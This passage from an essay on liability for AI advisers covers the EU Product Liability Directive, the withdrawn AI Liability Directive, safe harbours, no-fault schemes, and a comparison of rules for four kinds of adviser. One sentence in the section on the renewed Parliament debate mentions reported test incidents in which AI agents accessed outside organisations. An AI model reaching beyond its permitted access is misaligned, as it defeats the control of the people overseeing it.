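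### How the new Product Liability Directive treats opaque systems

Patients have found it difficult to sue software makers. Stanford HAI analysed 51 court cases about physical injuries involving AI or other software and found that developers are hard to hold liable under traditional rules because software is intangible and opaque.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) changes this in its member states, which have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

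The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the chest-pain patient's family sued the maker under these rules, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible.
2. At the family's request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
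3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the family has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes whichever the family could not fully prove.

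The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a court can accept that proof is excessively difficult even if the claimant does not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. A court also presumes a defect when a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.

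Opaque systems can therefore become expensive for their makers. Under the usual rules, the patient loses if nobody can work out why the system failed. Under the directive, that uncertainty may count against the maker, who then has to produce evidence that the system was safe or did not cause the injury. Good logs, good tests or an interpretable model could provide that evidence. The directive gives makers a reason to choose interpretable models where they have few drawbacks, without banning opaque models where they are much more accurate.

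The family could still lose. Everyone knows the system is imperfect, so rating a heart attack as low risk is not an obvious malfunction, and the family must at least show that a defect is likely. The maker might argue that its system is as safe as any such system can be, even though it misses a few heart attacks. The maker couldn't avoid liability merely by publishing the error rate, because under the directive's preamble, warnings don't make a defective product safe. But the family can't prove a defect just by pointing to a better product on the market, such as an interpretable rival.

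Makers also escape liability if they prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter for an opaque model whose flaw appeared only after years of use.

### What remains with the clinician

The directive leaves national negligence claims untouched, so the family can still sue the doctor, together with the hospital and the maker. If both a defect and the doctor's mistake caused the heart attack, the maker still owes the family full compensation. That gives the family more reason to sue the maker, but national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards.

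The directive also treats a hospital as the manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. A hospital that adapts an adviser to local patients, as Price and Cohen want hospitals to do, could therefore be liable even if it was not at fault.

Language models raise a further problem, because the directive covers software but not information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble says that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so a model that generates harmful treatment advice looks more like defective software than a newspaper. A maker could still argue that its model only supplied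 information and the doctor made the decision.

Outside medicine, the directive offers much less. It compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. April could not use it to claim for a lost job, or a rejected borrower for a lost loan. A defendant who spent longer in prison because of a wrong risk score would also have difficulty claiming, since the directive does not list loss of liberty.

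### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even before a claimant sued. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage.

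But the proposal excluded cases in which the AI "only provided information or advice" and a human then assessed the situation and acted, so it would not have helped in the chest-pain case even if it had passed. The Commission reasoned that the damage could be traced to the human's act, so causation would be no harder to prove than without AI. The difficulty in that case is deciding whether the doctor was careless to believe the adviser, since the discharge itself is easy to prove. Under the Commission's approach, the claim is also directed towards the doctor, who is least able to answer for the system's error.

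The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Parliament's internal market committee also considered the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's official history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

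Some supporters of stronger liability also disliked the proposal. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The study describes the original directive as worse than no legislation at all, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). A single operator would give patients an obvious defendant and spare them from proving that a doctor was careless. But if the hospital were the operator, it would have to pay for flaws it could not have found, unless it could recover the cost from the maker. In 2022, the Commission decided against strict liability partly because products that might justify it were not yet widely available.

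Parliament returned to the dispute on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable.

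Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, a Socialist and one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, had already argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

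The split does not follow party lines exactly. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Voss, a German conservative, joined Benifei in asking the Commission to bring back an updated directive. The renewed debate is largely about AI agents that act by themselves. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, introduces the subject with incidents in which agents reportedly accessed outside organisations during tests. A law written for such cases might again leave out a doctor who acts on an AI's advice.

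### Safe harbours and no-fault compensation

A safe harbour would protect doctors directly. If a doctor used a validated system as directed, for a patient within its approved limits, a court could not find the doctor negligent just because the advice was wrong. Maine tried something similar in the 1990s, when it let doctors in four specialties, including radiology and emergency medicine, use compliance with approved guidelines as a defence. Price and colleagues identified an incentive for doctors to ignore good AI advice that departs from usual care, and a safe harbour would remove that incentive.

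A safe harbour could also make doctors too ready to agree with the adviser, because following its advice would be the legally safe choice even when they had doubts. The chest-pain doctor should not be protected for ignoring the patient's worrying description of the pain. A sensible safe harbour would therefore exclude cases where the doctor overlooked a visible warning sign, but patients and doctors would then argue in court about which signs were visible. Patients would also lose someone to sue, so a safe harbour would be unfair unless the hospital, the adviser's maker or a fund had to pay instead.

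A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 would protect AI developers from some civil claims when professionals use their products, provided the developers publish information about their models. Doctors, for example, would know more about the product but could not share liability for those claims with its developer.

No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) includes it among the options for medical AI, along with insurance and changes to the standard of care. New Zealand already compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment this way. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover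 damages from anyone liable under it, for instance because the maker is insolvent.

Such a scheme would cover Selbst's undetectable errors. It would still have to separate harm caused by the error from harm caused by the illness, which can be the hardest part of a case involving a missed heart attack. It would also weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes unless hospitals and makers with more claims paid more into the fund. It would not give April the acknowledgement she wants. But it would address the doctor's complaint about unfair liability more completely than an explanation could, because it works even when an explanation would not have revealed the error.

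### Four cases compared

The best rule depends on the adviser's task and what its user can check. The table compares the strict requirement with three other rules. A reviewable-basis rule, like the FDA's exemption criterion, requires enough information for the user to review each recommendation. A validation-only rule requires testing and clear limits but no explanation. The third rule shifts liability, so the hospital or maker pays for errors that a careful user could not detect.

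| Adviser | Strict requirement | Reviewable basis | Validation only | Shift of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Poor: could exclude the most accurate systems | Partly useful: radiologists can check a marked area more easily than an all-clear | Good: later diagnoses reveal most errors | Good: covers cancers that a careful radiologist could not see |
| Intensive-care alarm | Partly useful: developers can inspect the model, but staff have no time to | Poor: review could delay treatment | Good: tests can count missed emergencies and false alarms | Good: staff have no fair chance to find the error |
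| Language model proposing treatment | Poor: no interpretable model can do the same work | Good: doctors can check cited evidence against the patient's record | Insufficient: the tasks are too varied to test them all | Partly useful: pays for injuries, but the doctor still has to discuss the choice |
| Sentencing score | Good: simple models can be about as accurate | Partly useful: helps the judge, but may not let the defendant test the score | Insufficient: average accuracy does not justify an individual sentence | Poor: money is a weak remedy for lost liberty |

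Validation suits the mammogram reader because screening programmes see many women and eventually learn about most of the missed cancers that matter. They learn about these cancers only if they follow up the women who received an all-clear as well as those who had a biopsy.

The intensive-care alarm differs because its silence is also advice. A nurse can go to the patient when the alarm sounds, but nothing prompts the nurse when it misses an emergency. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider a safety product's failure to prevent harm when they decide whether it is defective, and the preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. The maker would therefore have a reason to reduce missed emergencies. But staff would start to ignore an alarm that sounded constantly, so validation has to measure how quickly they respond on a working ward as well as how many emergencies the software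 detects.

A language model may propose treatments for thousands of conditions, many of which are too rare to provide useful error rates. It helps if the doctor can check the basis for a proposal, such as a guideline, because the doctor usually has time to read it and needs reasons to discuss with the patient. The model should abstain when it can't find evidence that applies. Even when it does find such evidence, the doctor has to consider what the patient values and what the model has omitted, so a hospital that cut consultations to save time would remove most of the protection.

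A strict requirement is easiest to defend for the sentencing score, since the studies Rudin cites suggest it would reduce accuracy only slightly. Validation is less reliable here than in medicine, because it relies on records of rearrests rather than new crimes, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Changing who pays damages would achieve little, because judges rarely face negligence claims. If the formula were simple and public, a defendant could show the judge how much a wrong entry had changed the score, which Loomis could not do.
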